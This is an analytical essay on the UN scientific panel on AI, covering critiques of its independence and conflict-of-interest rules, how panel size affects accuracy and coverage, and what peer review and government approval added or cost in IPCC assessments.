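A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel was asking the public to trust its members simply because they are scientists. They say outsiders lack the information to check whether anybody has captured the panel, though they do not accuse anybody of having done so.

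The panel depends partly on voluntary contributions from governments that it advises. It thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain for their support, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It does not publish the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the support came in kind. Bengio told the General Assembly that further in-person meetings were vital and asked delegates to help pay for them. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that no country's money is tied to a particular product.

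They also accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement, although its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. They quote the report as saying "no member endorses every point", but the actual wording is less damning: no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The panel does report disputes among researchers, such as the conflicting findings on young workers' jobs, and lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including economy-wide productivity and whether governance measures work.

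Readers can't see where the 40 members disagreed. There were certainly arguments, since Ressa recalled "moments of hair-tearing frustration", but the rule on dissent produced no record of them. This may be because members could only accept or refuse the whole text at the end. A member who doubts one finding is unlikely to reject 58 pages over it. The safety report's rule, which lets an adviser object in print to a particular point, is better suited to ordinary scientific disagreement.

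Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel criticises developers for testing their own systems, then relies heavily on what they call developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence. Their example is the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling. This is a poor example because the main work on it in the panel's reference list comes from METR, which doesn't develop models. Their general point is sound, however. The list includes documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but, unlike the safety report's list, doesn't mark them as company sources. The criticism applies more strongly to the September brief, because the two companies involved in the incident supplied some of the evidence about it. No assessor could have avoided this, and the panel could compare the companies' accounts with METR's investigation.

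Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they say the report prioritizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which they say mirrors the research interests of prominent panel members. Only two of the report's eight main findings are mostly about advancing capabilities or agents. The others cover subjects such as languages, unequal access, human rights and the concentration of AI development. On its web page for the report, however, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the "central warning" is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects.

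Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects more narrowly to the report's definition of AI, which describes systems that perceive, learn and act but doesn't mention the people who design and train them. In Salvaggio's view, the panel was trying to be neutral but ended up taking a political side. The omission matters little within the report because, as Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". It would matter more if legislators copied the definition into a law, because a court applying that law might have to decide whether the developer is responsible.

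The last of these criticisms is that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, coordinates the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the secretariat and the office. Governments had the same worry when they negotiated the resolution. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to give the office the job and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies, partly because those agencies compete for money and mandates and sometimes give governments self-serving advice. Staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union did join the secretariat, but the office still coordinates it.

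The UN does not appear to have answered Tucker and colleagues directly. Its standing reply, repeated in the September press release, is that the secretariat plays an "enabling" role and does not direct the scientific work or approve the findings. This addresses formal control but not the less visible influence of people who help to organise the meetings, draft the text and write the publicity. The passage recommending a UN platform raises the question of such influence. The members may well have reached that view unaided, and published drafts would show whether they did.

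### Who can see the members' interests

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. They have also promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. When the European Union asked in June how the panel handles conflicts in practice, Ressa replied that disclosure is continuous, that access to meetings and documents is strictly limited, and that members raise any concern about undue influence among themselves. The panel has not published members' declarations of interest.

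Other scientific bodies differ in how much they reveal about their experts' interests, according to the comparison by Tucker and colleagues. The European Medicines Agency lets anyone search a database of its experts' declaration forms. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

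The UN panel most closely resembles the IPCC, so its secrecy about conflicts of interest is not unusual, but it seems to lack the IPCC's conflict-of-interest committee. If members police one another, colleagues have to raise a member's conflict, and they may hesitate after months of working together. The IPCC's approach may also be too lenient for AI, because industry funds much of the research and some of the panel's members work for companies whose products it assesses. Those members are more like medicines experts with ties to drug companies, and the European Medicines Agency has a database to expose such ties.

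Tucker and colleagues ask for public declarations, a standing committee and rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. Their own article discloses that Dignum belonged to the advisory body that proposed the panel. The editors add that their publication has received money from the Omidyar Network, which also helps fund the panel. Readers can consider both facts and still find the arguments good.

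The panel could adopt most of this without returning to the General Assembly, because the resolution leaves its procedures to the co-chairs and vice-chairs. The declarations already exist, so publishing them would hardly delay the 2027 report. Some experts from industry might resign rather than have their shareholdings made public, and the panel would lose people who know how the most capable models work. The panel could reduce that loss by publishing the types of interest but not the amounts.

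## How many experts a review needs

Adding experts to a review may make its judgments more accurate, widen the range of subjects it covers, spread out the work, and make governments readier to accept the result. Each of these benefits stops growing at a different number of experts, so a total such as the safety report's "over 100 experts" doesn't show whether a review has enough people of the right kind.

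### How averaging reduces error

Suppose that n experts each estimate the same quantity, such as the length of software task that AI systems will be able to complete next year. Each expert's error has variance s², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Any two experts' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To find the variance of the average, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n². There are n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, so the average has error variance

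[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding experts reduces (1 − r)/n, the part of the error variance that comes from each person's own mistakes, but not r, the part that comes from mistakes they share. The table gives the error variance in multiples of s².

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.1225 | 0.3175 |
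| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.307 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten experts' estimates removes 63% of a single expert's error variance. Thirty more experts remove another 5 percentage points, and a further sixty remove about 1. Five experts whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 do better than any number of experts at 0.3. A sponsor with ten places to fill therefore gains more by finding people who rely on different data and methods than by adding ninety places. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true correlation probably varies from question to question.

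The formula also assumes that the experts' errors average zero in the long run. If the experts share a bias of b, the expected squared error is b² plus the variance above. When b equals s, the expected squared error is 1.37s² with ten experts and 1.307s² with a hundred, a reduction of less than 5%. The larger panel may even do more harm, because readers are more likely to trust a wrong answer when more experts agree on it.

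Experts also differ in skill, and a review is rarely an average of their numerical estimates. A few people write the text, and the rest try to persuade them to change it. The formula is a guide to when adding more experts stops improving accuracy much, but it can't determine the size of a panel.

### Experiments with groups

Averaging people's judgments works very well on some tasks. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment in which Gordon had 200 people rank ten items by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, while the averaged ranking had a correlation of 0.94. People comparing weights have little reason to make the same mistakes, so their errors mostly cancel.

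*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports less favorable results for averaging people's guesses. In three experiments, the average guess was off by 1.8% for the length of a paper strip, 16.5% for the number of candies in a jar and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book. The best individual guesses were off by 2% or less, but nobody could have known beforehand who would make them.

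*Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) uses the same experiments to examine group size. For the paper strip, larger groups were always more likely to come within 5% of the truth. For the candies and the pages, the chance of a very accurate average peaked at a certain group size and then fell, probably because a small group sometimes lands near the right answer by luck, while a large one reliably settles on the wrong answer. Adding people can therefore make an average more stable without making it more accurate, though this is hardly a reason to prefer small panels.

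*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested the usual explanations of crowd accuracy, including the idea that individual estimates are unbiased, on professional economic forecasters, and the data supported none of them. Mathematically, though, the error of an average estimate is never larger than the average error of the individual estimates, so an official who can't tell which expert is best should still ask several.

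Discussion can undo some of the benefit. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) explains that people who see one another's predictions make more similar ones, and the group may then do worse. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence made estimates more alike (a higher r in the formula) but no more accurate. Panel members still have to talk, because one may know that a study the others rely on is flawed, but they can write down their own judgements first.

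Several established methods collect experts' answers separately before sharing them. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, a coordinator circulates the answers and the reasons, and the experts can revise their answers in further rounds. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert gives a private estimate with a range, the group discusses the differences, and each expert then gives a second private estimate. The coordinator averages the second set.

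In performance-weighted elicitation, experts first answer questions from their field to which the organiser already knows the answers. The organiser then gives more weight in the average to experts whose ranges were narrow and contained the truth about as often as their stated confidence implied.

This last method is hard to apply to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests), tried to persuade one another. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could have been chance. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Individuals may differ more than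 groups, but an organiser would have had little reason to favour either specialists or superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise finds no empirical basis for weighting knowledge of AI against skill in forecasting.

The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of the existing trend. Any review that prints expert forecasts, as the 2026 safety report does, could therefore print the extrapolated trend beside them with very little extra work.

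### Whether AI experts make the same mistakes

The 2022 tournament also contains evidence of shared error, since specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

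The same institute now surveys a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and 60 superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the test had only 15 problems, so the score is rough.

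Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

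Recruiting from several disciplines would not have helped much. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons between its groups of experts and found statistically significant differences in only 32, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Economists were no more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the industry were no more optimistic. Individuals, however, disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts saw at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. A sponsor who wants experts who make different errors should therefore look at candidates' past predictions and the reasons for them rather than their job titles.

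A differently chosen crowd made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, the mathematics test, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also close on three other tests, but they underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points and AI companies' revenue by almost half.

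In the second half of 2025, by contrast, the commentator Benjamin Todd, a member of the monthly panel, forecast a best score of only 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the other members. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The panel's members were more distinguished than the newsletter's readers, but their forecasts were less accurate.

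A small team made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Averaging their view with the expert panel's would probably have been more accurate than either alone, because the two erred in opposite directions. But before the results came in, many sponsors would have excluded such a team as too extreme.

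The evidence for a shared bias has limits. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Low forecasts can also reflect the exact terms of a question. Experts and superforecasters gave median probabilities of 20.4% and 20.5% to AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, and that some forecasters may have allowed for this. Others may have missed a relevant statement by the head of Google DeepMind or read the question differently.

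The wording of a question can matter far more than the number of people who answer it. In a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When the researchers estimated when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098 (Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026)). A larger sample would not close this 56-year gap between two such similar questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that an earlier round with 2,778 researchers gave 2047 for the first question, 13 years sooner than a survey of 738 the year before. AI's progress between those two surveys probably explains most of that shift, and the larger sample very little.

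### Covering the subject and sharing the work

Covering more subjects is a better reason to go beyond ten people than improving accuracy. A review of general-purpose AI needs people who know the research on cyberattacks, labour markets and other subjects, and extra computer scientists can't replace them. A report that covers 20 subjects needs about 40 people if each subject has two specialists, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. A third specialist on each would add 20 more people and help mainly where the first two disagree. A report on one security incident might need specialists in only three or four subjects.

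The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* applies this reasoning to the scientific panel that advises the European Commission on AI. It proposes that when one expert leads on a piece of advice, the panel's secretariat should choose contributors whose expertise complements that person's. This is a better rule than a minimum number of contributors, because a group can meet a minimum even if its members all have the same expertise.

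Extra people also share the work. Ten people can read ten times as many papers as one, but tasks such as reconciling two chapters don't divide as well. The number of pairs who may need to consult each other also grows quickly, from 45 among ten people to 780 among 40 and 4,950 among 100. Working groups reduce the number of conversations, but they also lead to duplicated work and gaps between chapters. The UN panel's reference list, which includes some works two or three times, is a mild example of this duplication.

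A small panel can cover more subjects by using consultants instead of adding members. A consultant might write a background paper on computer chips in two weeks and take no part in later debates, so the number of people who must agree stays the same. The panel should name its consultants, because they influence its conclusion when they choose which studies to include.

Open calls for evidence bring in research that no member knows about. In *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*, their submission on the design of the UN panel, the civil society organisations ECNL and Global Partners Digital asked for open consultation so that outsiders could submit evidence. A response published by the Internet Governance Forum proposed holding open calls earlier, to help choose the panel's subjects. Calls favour organisations with staff to answer them, such as large companies,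 and somebody has to read the submissions. At half an hour each, the 200 comments that the National Academies received on their climate study would take one person two and a half weeks to read.

### What people wanted from the UN panel

Responses to the UN's consultation differed widely on the right size. ECNL and Global Partners Digital suggested 50 to 100 members, which would allow a balanced membership while keeping the panel small enough to deliberate. They wanted experts from civil society, business, standards bodies, academia, international organisations and governments, as well as people whom AI systems affect. One woman and one man from each of the UN's five regions, for each of those six kinds of institution, would already make 60 members. They also wanted the UN to pay for participation, since people from under-represented groups can seldom afford to volunteer.

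Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, preferred 35 to 50 experts in flexible working groups, with a separate scientific board for oversight and peer review and a small secretariat. They thought this lean structure would let the panel advise quickly. The first draft of the resolution, dated 19 March 2025, proposed only 20 experts. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed that number as small and agile enough to keep up with innovation. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, put more weight on equal participation by different stakeholders and on covering AI's benefits.

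Researchers at Oxford proposed dividing the UN panel's work among several groups. Morse (2025), in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, gives the full plan, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* summarises it. Working groups would write reports twice a year and when events required, and an expert committee would draft the annual report. An advisory council could then add dissenting footnotes, amend the wording by a two-thirds majority and approve the result. Separating the drafters from the people who bring political support is sensible, but letting the council amend the text is riskier, because its members might weaken unwelcome findings.

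Accuracy matters little in choosing between 20 members and 100, because with r at 0.3 the larger panel would cut the error variance only from 0.335s² to 0.307s². The disagreement was about coverage, speed and who should be represented. The General Assembly settled on 40 members, within the range that Dignum and colleagues had suggested, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that all five regions have seats.

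Whether governments accept a review depends more on who takes part than on how many do. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, to the group that advises Bengio on the safety report. Someone in that post can take findings directly to ministers, and a second Canadian would add much less. But having citizens on a panel doesn't guarantee that a government will accept it. The United States voted against the UN panel's appointments, although two of the members are American.

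### Who actually wrote it

Critics of large pools can fairly argue that a long list of names hides who wrote the report. A reader who sees "over 100 experts" may assume that a hundred people examined and support each finding. The 2026 safety report has 33 writers, and most of the other contributors advised or commented. If three people wrote a passage and nobody else checked it closely, the formula gives an error variance of 0.53s², compared with 0.307s² for a hundred experts. Reviewers do catch mistakes, so the real variance is probably lower than 0.53s². But in a group of a hundred, each contributor can assume that someone else has checked a doubtful sentence.

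Size isn't the main cause of this problem, however. The IPCC has far more authors than the UN panel but names those responsible for each chapter, while the UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident names no individual writers.

A large pool of experts also gives some protection against a sponsor who wants a particular answer. The US energy secretary needed only five sceptics for the 2025 climate report. He would have had great trouble finding a hundred with relevant expertise, and more than 85 scientists soon contributed to a critique of the report. A large pool doesn't help if the sponsor's allies do all the drafting, so the protection works only when readers can see who wrote what.

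A review of any size could list, for each chapter, who drafted it, who advised, who only commented, and whether the contributors endorse the text. Some experts may fear lobbying or pressure from their own governments if readers can trace a chapter to them. Publishing the list only with the final report would at least protect them from pressure to change the draft.

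## What peer review and government review add, and what they cost

When a government says that experts reviewed a report on AI, it may mean that journals reviewed the studies the report cites, that outside experts read the draft, that officials commented on it, or that governments agreed to the wording. Each check catches different errors, so a report can pass one and still contain mistakes that another would have caught.

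| Check | Who does it | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review of the sources | Journal reviewers, before the assessment begins | Weak methods or faulty reasoning in a single study | Invented data; an assessor's misreading of a sound study |
| Peer review of the draft | Experts who did not write it | Omissions, contradictions, claims stronger than the evidence | Assumptions that the whole field shares |
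| Government review | Officials | Unclear or unsupported statements, especially about their own country | Technical errors that officials can't recognise |
| Government approval | Delegates who must all agree | Wording that governments would read in different ways | Correct but unwelcome findings, which delegates may remove |

The International AI Safety Report puts its drafts through peer review and government review.

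### Grading research that no journal has reviewed

AI assessors can't insist on peer-reviewed sources because, as Pouget and colleagues explain, researchers often publish important work on advanced AI outside journals so that it has an effect sooner. Climate assessments have a milder form of this problem. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), an independent review of the IPCC by a body of national science academies, cites a count of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's third assessment. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science, 59% in the one on impacts, and 36% in the one on cutting emissions.

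Unreviewed research can mislead even experts. In late 2024 a doctoral student at MIT released a preprint reporting that scientists at a large company had discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool. Prominent economists praised it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked the website hosting the preprint to withdraw it. An assessment with an evidence cut-off in December 2024 could have cited the result in good faith. Journal reviewers might have missed the problem too, since they seldom see the raw data.

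The IPCC's rules for its 2007 report required authors to judge the quality of each unreviewed source and label it in the reference list. The InterAcademy Council found that authors did not always follow these rules and had labelled few such sources. It recommended clearer guidance and a list of unacceptable material. Many respondents to its questionnaire would have excluded blogs, press releases, newspaper articles, advocacy groups' reports and proprietary data.

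A list like that would suit AI badly, because some of the best evidence appears in a developer's report or on a research group's blog. Assessors could instead grade each source by how far outsiders can check it:

- **High:** an independent team has repeated the result.
- **Medium:** the source gives enough data and detail for somebody to repeat the result, but nobody has.
- **Low:** the source states the result without enough detail to check it.

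They could then lower the grade if the publisher benefits from the result. A developer's statement that its model passed a safety test deserves more suspicion than a statement that the model failed. A finding that rests only on low-grade sources should never be labelled "high confidence" or similar. The safety report's asterisks show which sources come from companies, but not whether anyone has repeated the work. A small panel wouldn't have time to read the methods of every source, but it could grade the sources behind its main findings.

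### The glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts put the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" as very high if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The source was a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. The volume's next sentence contradicted this claim by projecting that the glaciers would only shrink, from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, by the same year.

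In March 2010, amid growing criticism of the 2007 report, the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC had kept a record of every review comment and the writers' notes on it, so the Council could trace how the glacier claim got through review.

Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. The second draft drew 12 expert comments on the section, two of which related to the error. David Saltz of Ben Gurion University pointed out the contradiction, and the writers' note on his comment reads "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the Karakoram, a range in the west where some glaciers were growing, and supplied references. The writers noted that they couldn't get hold of these and would consider them for the final version. They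 left the text unchanged, and the review editors, whose job was to make sure that authors dealt with such comments, did not stop them.

India's government questioned the claim in the draft summary, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should be removed. The writers then removed the boxes from the summary and shortened its regional text, but the sentence stayed in the chapter. India's comment shows what government review can add, because a reviewer didn't need to know about glaciers to notice that an alarming claim had no source.

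Peer reviewers found the error in the draft, but the writers did not act on their comments, so more reviewers would have helped little. The volume's two drafts drew about 37,000 comments, including 671 on the second draft of the chapter on Asia, which made the useful ones easy to overlook.

The InterAcademy Council designed its main reform to address that problem. Soon after the comments arrived, review editors would write a summary of the most significant issues. Authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and ignore editorial ones. The Council also wanted review editors to use their authority more fully. It noted that the review was not truly independent, because the scientists leading each working group also chose its review editors. As one option, it suggested that a small group of experts oversee the review and report to a new executive committee.

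The IPCC created an executive committee in 2011, Hughes writes in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a report on lessons for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections. The committee consists of the IPCC's chair, its vice-chairs and the co-chairs of its working groups. These are largely the people responsible for the reports, so the committee alone doesn't make the review independent.

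The Council also proposed that governments send written comments before the session that approves a summary, to keep new issues from coming up there. Governments now do this, but delegates can still raise new points at the session.

### Quick and full reviews in medicine

Medical researchers have tested what a hurried review loses. A systematic review sets rules in advance, searches for every study that meets them, and usually has two people decide independently which studies to include. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) reports that this takes 67 weeks on average from registration to publication. A rapid review takes shortcuts, such as searching one database or having one person choose the studies. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* (Abou-Setta, Jeyaraman and colleagues, 2016) examined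 29 organisations that produce rapid reviews and found that the reviews took 3.2 months on average.

Rapid and systematic reviews usually agree. Marshall and colleagues cite a comparison of 16 pairs of reviews on the same topics, in which two of the rapid reviews (12.5%) differed from the systematic ones in important ways. That is slightly more than the 10% risk of a wrong answer that the typical respondent would accept in a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers. But with only 16 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

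Abou-Setta and colleagues summarise nine comparative studies. In one, quick Scottish appraisals of medicines and technologies reached the same verdict as fuller ones by NICE, the body that advises England's health service, in 20 of 21 cases. In another, quick and full evaluations of 39 medical procedures agreed about 90% of the time. One rapid review found only 3 of the 44 trials that a systematic review had found, yet reached the same main conclusion. That agreement offers limited reassurance, because a reader of the rapid review alone could not have known that the other 41 trials would agree.

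*A scoping review of rapid review methods* reports that one rapid review concluded that potato peel worked as a dressing for burns, while a systematic review concluded that it didn't. Their searches covered the same dates, but only 15% of the trials appeared in both reviews.

Marshall and colleagues tested which shortcuts do the most harm, using 2,512 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical treatments. They removed the studies each shortcut would have missed and recalculated the main result. The table shows how often the estimated effect changed by at least 5% or the shortcut left no usable data.

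| Shortcut | Reviews affected |
|---|---|
| Search only PubMed, a free medical database | 19% |
| Ignore studies more than 20 years old | 29% |
| Ignore trials with fewer than 50 people | 32% |
| Ignore studies more than 10 years old | 61% |
| Use only the largest trial | 66% |
| Ignore studies more than 5 years old | 81% |

The five-year limit did so much harm partly because it left about half of the reviews with no usable data. It would probably do less harm in AI, where most of the relevant research is recent. Marshall and colleagues found no sign that any shortcut biased results in a particular direction, so a reader can't correct for the error by assuming, say, that rapid reviews are too optimistic.

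A real search may miss more studies than the simulated one, which counted every study in PubMed as found. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, repeated the searches for 60 Cochrane reviews using 14 shorter methods. Depending on the method, conclusions were likely to change in 8% to 27% of cases. The most reliable short method still required searching three databases and checking reference lists by hand.

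Relying on one person to choose the studies is also risky. In a trial cited in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, a single reader missed 13% of the relevant studies and a pair missed 3%. Using one reader saved about 60% of the screening time. Evidence is mixed on whether the missing studies matter. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one study in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases and another in which it changed none. A compromise that takes little extra time is for a second person to check a sample. According to *Discrete choice experiment to determine preferences of decision-makers in healthcare*, one team found important inaccuracies when a single reviewer extracted the data, and better results when a second reviewer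 checked 20% of the work.

These findings apply only loosely to a rapid panel on AI. Medical reviewers mostly combine trials of similar treatments, while an AI panel has to weigh very different kinds of evidence. The studies are also better evidence about hurried searching than about peer review, because 94% of the organisations that Abou-Setta and colleagues examined had somebody review their rapid reports, though often only colleagues. *A scoping review of rapid review methods* describes a small but more relevant comparison of six quick reports with the versions later published after peer review. The conclusions differed in one. Six reports are too few to give a reliable rate, and the authors may have revised them for reasons other than peer review.

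### What governments gain from approving the text

Supporters of government approval argue that it commits governments to the result. *Governmental approval* says that the procedure "creates ownership" of the content, and the IPCC (2018) describes endorsement as governments' acknowledgement that a report is definitive. Hughes adds that officials learn the science while they prepare comments and agree on a national position. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Chris Field, who co-chaired the 2014 report's working group on impacts, called the process "a little jewel" because scientists can test their explanations on the people who will use them.

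Approval can also give authority to a finding that powerful governments dislike. In 2013 the scientists writing the physical science volume wanted the summary to say that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time. This implies a limit on total future emissions, known as a carbon budget. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected, according to *Changing climate change*, and the passage was reportedly the last that delegates approved. Review comments and rumours had led the scientists to expect objections, and they had prepared for them. The finding stayed in the summary, and the text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words in the draft to 275 in the final version.

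But most of the IPCC's 195 member governments take little part in approval. Hughes reports that about 120 attend its plenary sessions and around 40 take an active part in decisions and approval. For the rest, approval mostly means that they didn't object. One administration's agreement also doesn't bind the next. The United States joined the consensus on the 2021 summary, but four years later its Energy Department published the five sceptics' climate report. Legislators may also not know the findings that their country's delegates approved. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* reports this gap in Britain, which regularly takes part in the process.

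### What governments remove

The best-known case of material being removed during government approval is the 2014 IPCC summary on cutting emissions. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft that went to governments with the approved version. The approved version left out three figures and ten panels (the separate charts within figures) that showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Both subjects were relevant to which countries should do more, and governments were then negotiating what became the 2015 Paris Agreement.

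Even that summary grew by 27% overall. Mach and colleagues examined eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments, and all eight grew, by 17% to 53%. This counts against the idea that governments mainly cut text. Their changes could still have diluted the findings, because added words can soften a finding as well as explain it.

They looked most closely at the 2014 summary on impacts, which changed in 886 places after governments received the draft. Authors made 598 of the changes before the approval session, largely in response to written comments, and these mostly improved clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The other 288 came during the session and more often concerned policy relevance, extra examples or emphasis. So about two-thirds of the changes, including most of those that improved the science, came before governments began negotiating the text. This is a strong argument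 for having governments review drafts without also approving them. However, Field was one of the researchers, and the team chose this summary because they knew it best, so they were partly judging their own group's work.

Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, analysed 3,646 of the 4,954 written comments that governments sent on the draft of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions. Authors incorporated 31% of the comments analysed, and 8% led to deletions. Authors were more likely to accept a comment from the government of the country where they worked. Crippa and Bayer found no sign of direct pressure, since authors employed by governments showed no such favouritism. They think academics gain from pleasing a government that funds research and makes appointments.

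They go too far in treating accepted comments as a measure of political influence. In one of their own examples, the US asked in a comment why solar and wind power had similar capacity but different shares of the electricity market. The authors added an explanation, which simply improved the text. The finding about home governments is more worrying, because most of the authors come from rich countries, which also send the most comments. The United States alone sent 540 of those analysed.

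The claim that government approval makes the science sound milder has less support. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matched claims from all six IPCC assessments and newspaper reports about them. The approved summaries leaned towards the more severe end of the technical evidence but stayed within the accepted scientific ranges. The study compared them with technical summaries rather than with their own drafts, so it can't separate the governments' influence from the authors'. Governments might have toned down an even more severe draft. Still, a policymaker who reads only the approved summary doesn't seem to get a milder version of the science.

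Governments may be more likely to weaken findings about who is to blame than findings about nature. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes a leaked draft that named "vested interests" as an obstacle to ambitious change. The final summary in 2023 omitted the phrase. Drafts lose sentences for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the 2014 case, but it fits the same pattern. If governments had to approve an AI summary, they would probably be most likely to weaken or cut passages that compare countries' laws or name the companies with the weakest safeguards, which are among the passages regulators most need.

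### What the checks cost, and what a rapid panel can keep

| Check | Time in a large assessment | What a rapid panel can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review of the sources | None for the assessors, but waiting for journals would exclude recent work | Grades for the sources behind the main findings |
| Peer review of the draft | About eight weeks a round at the IPCC, plus rewriting | A few named reviewers, with published replies |
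| Government review | At least eight weeks, usually alongside the experts' second round, and nearly seven more for the 2021 summary | One short comment period, at the same time as the expert review |
| Government approval | About seven weeks in 2021, from the close of comments to the end of the session | Nothing |

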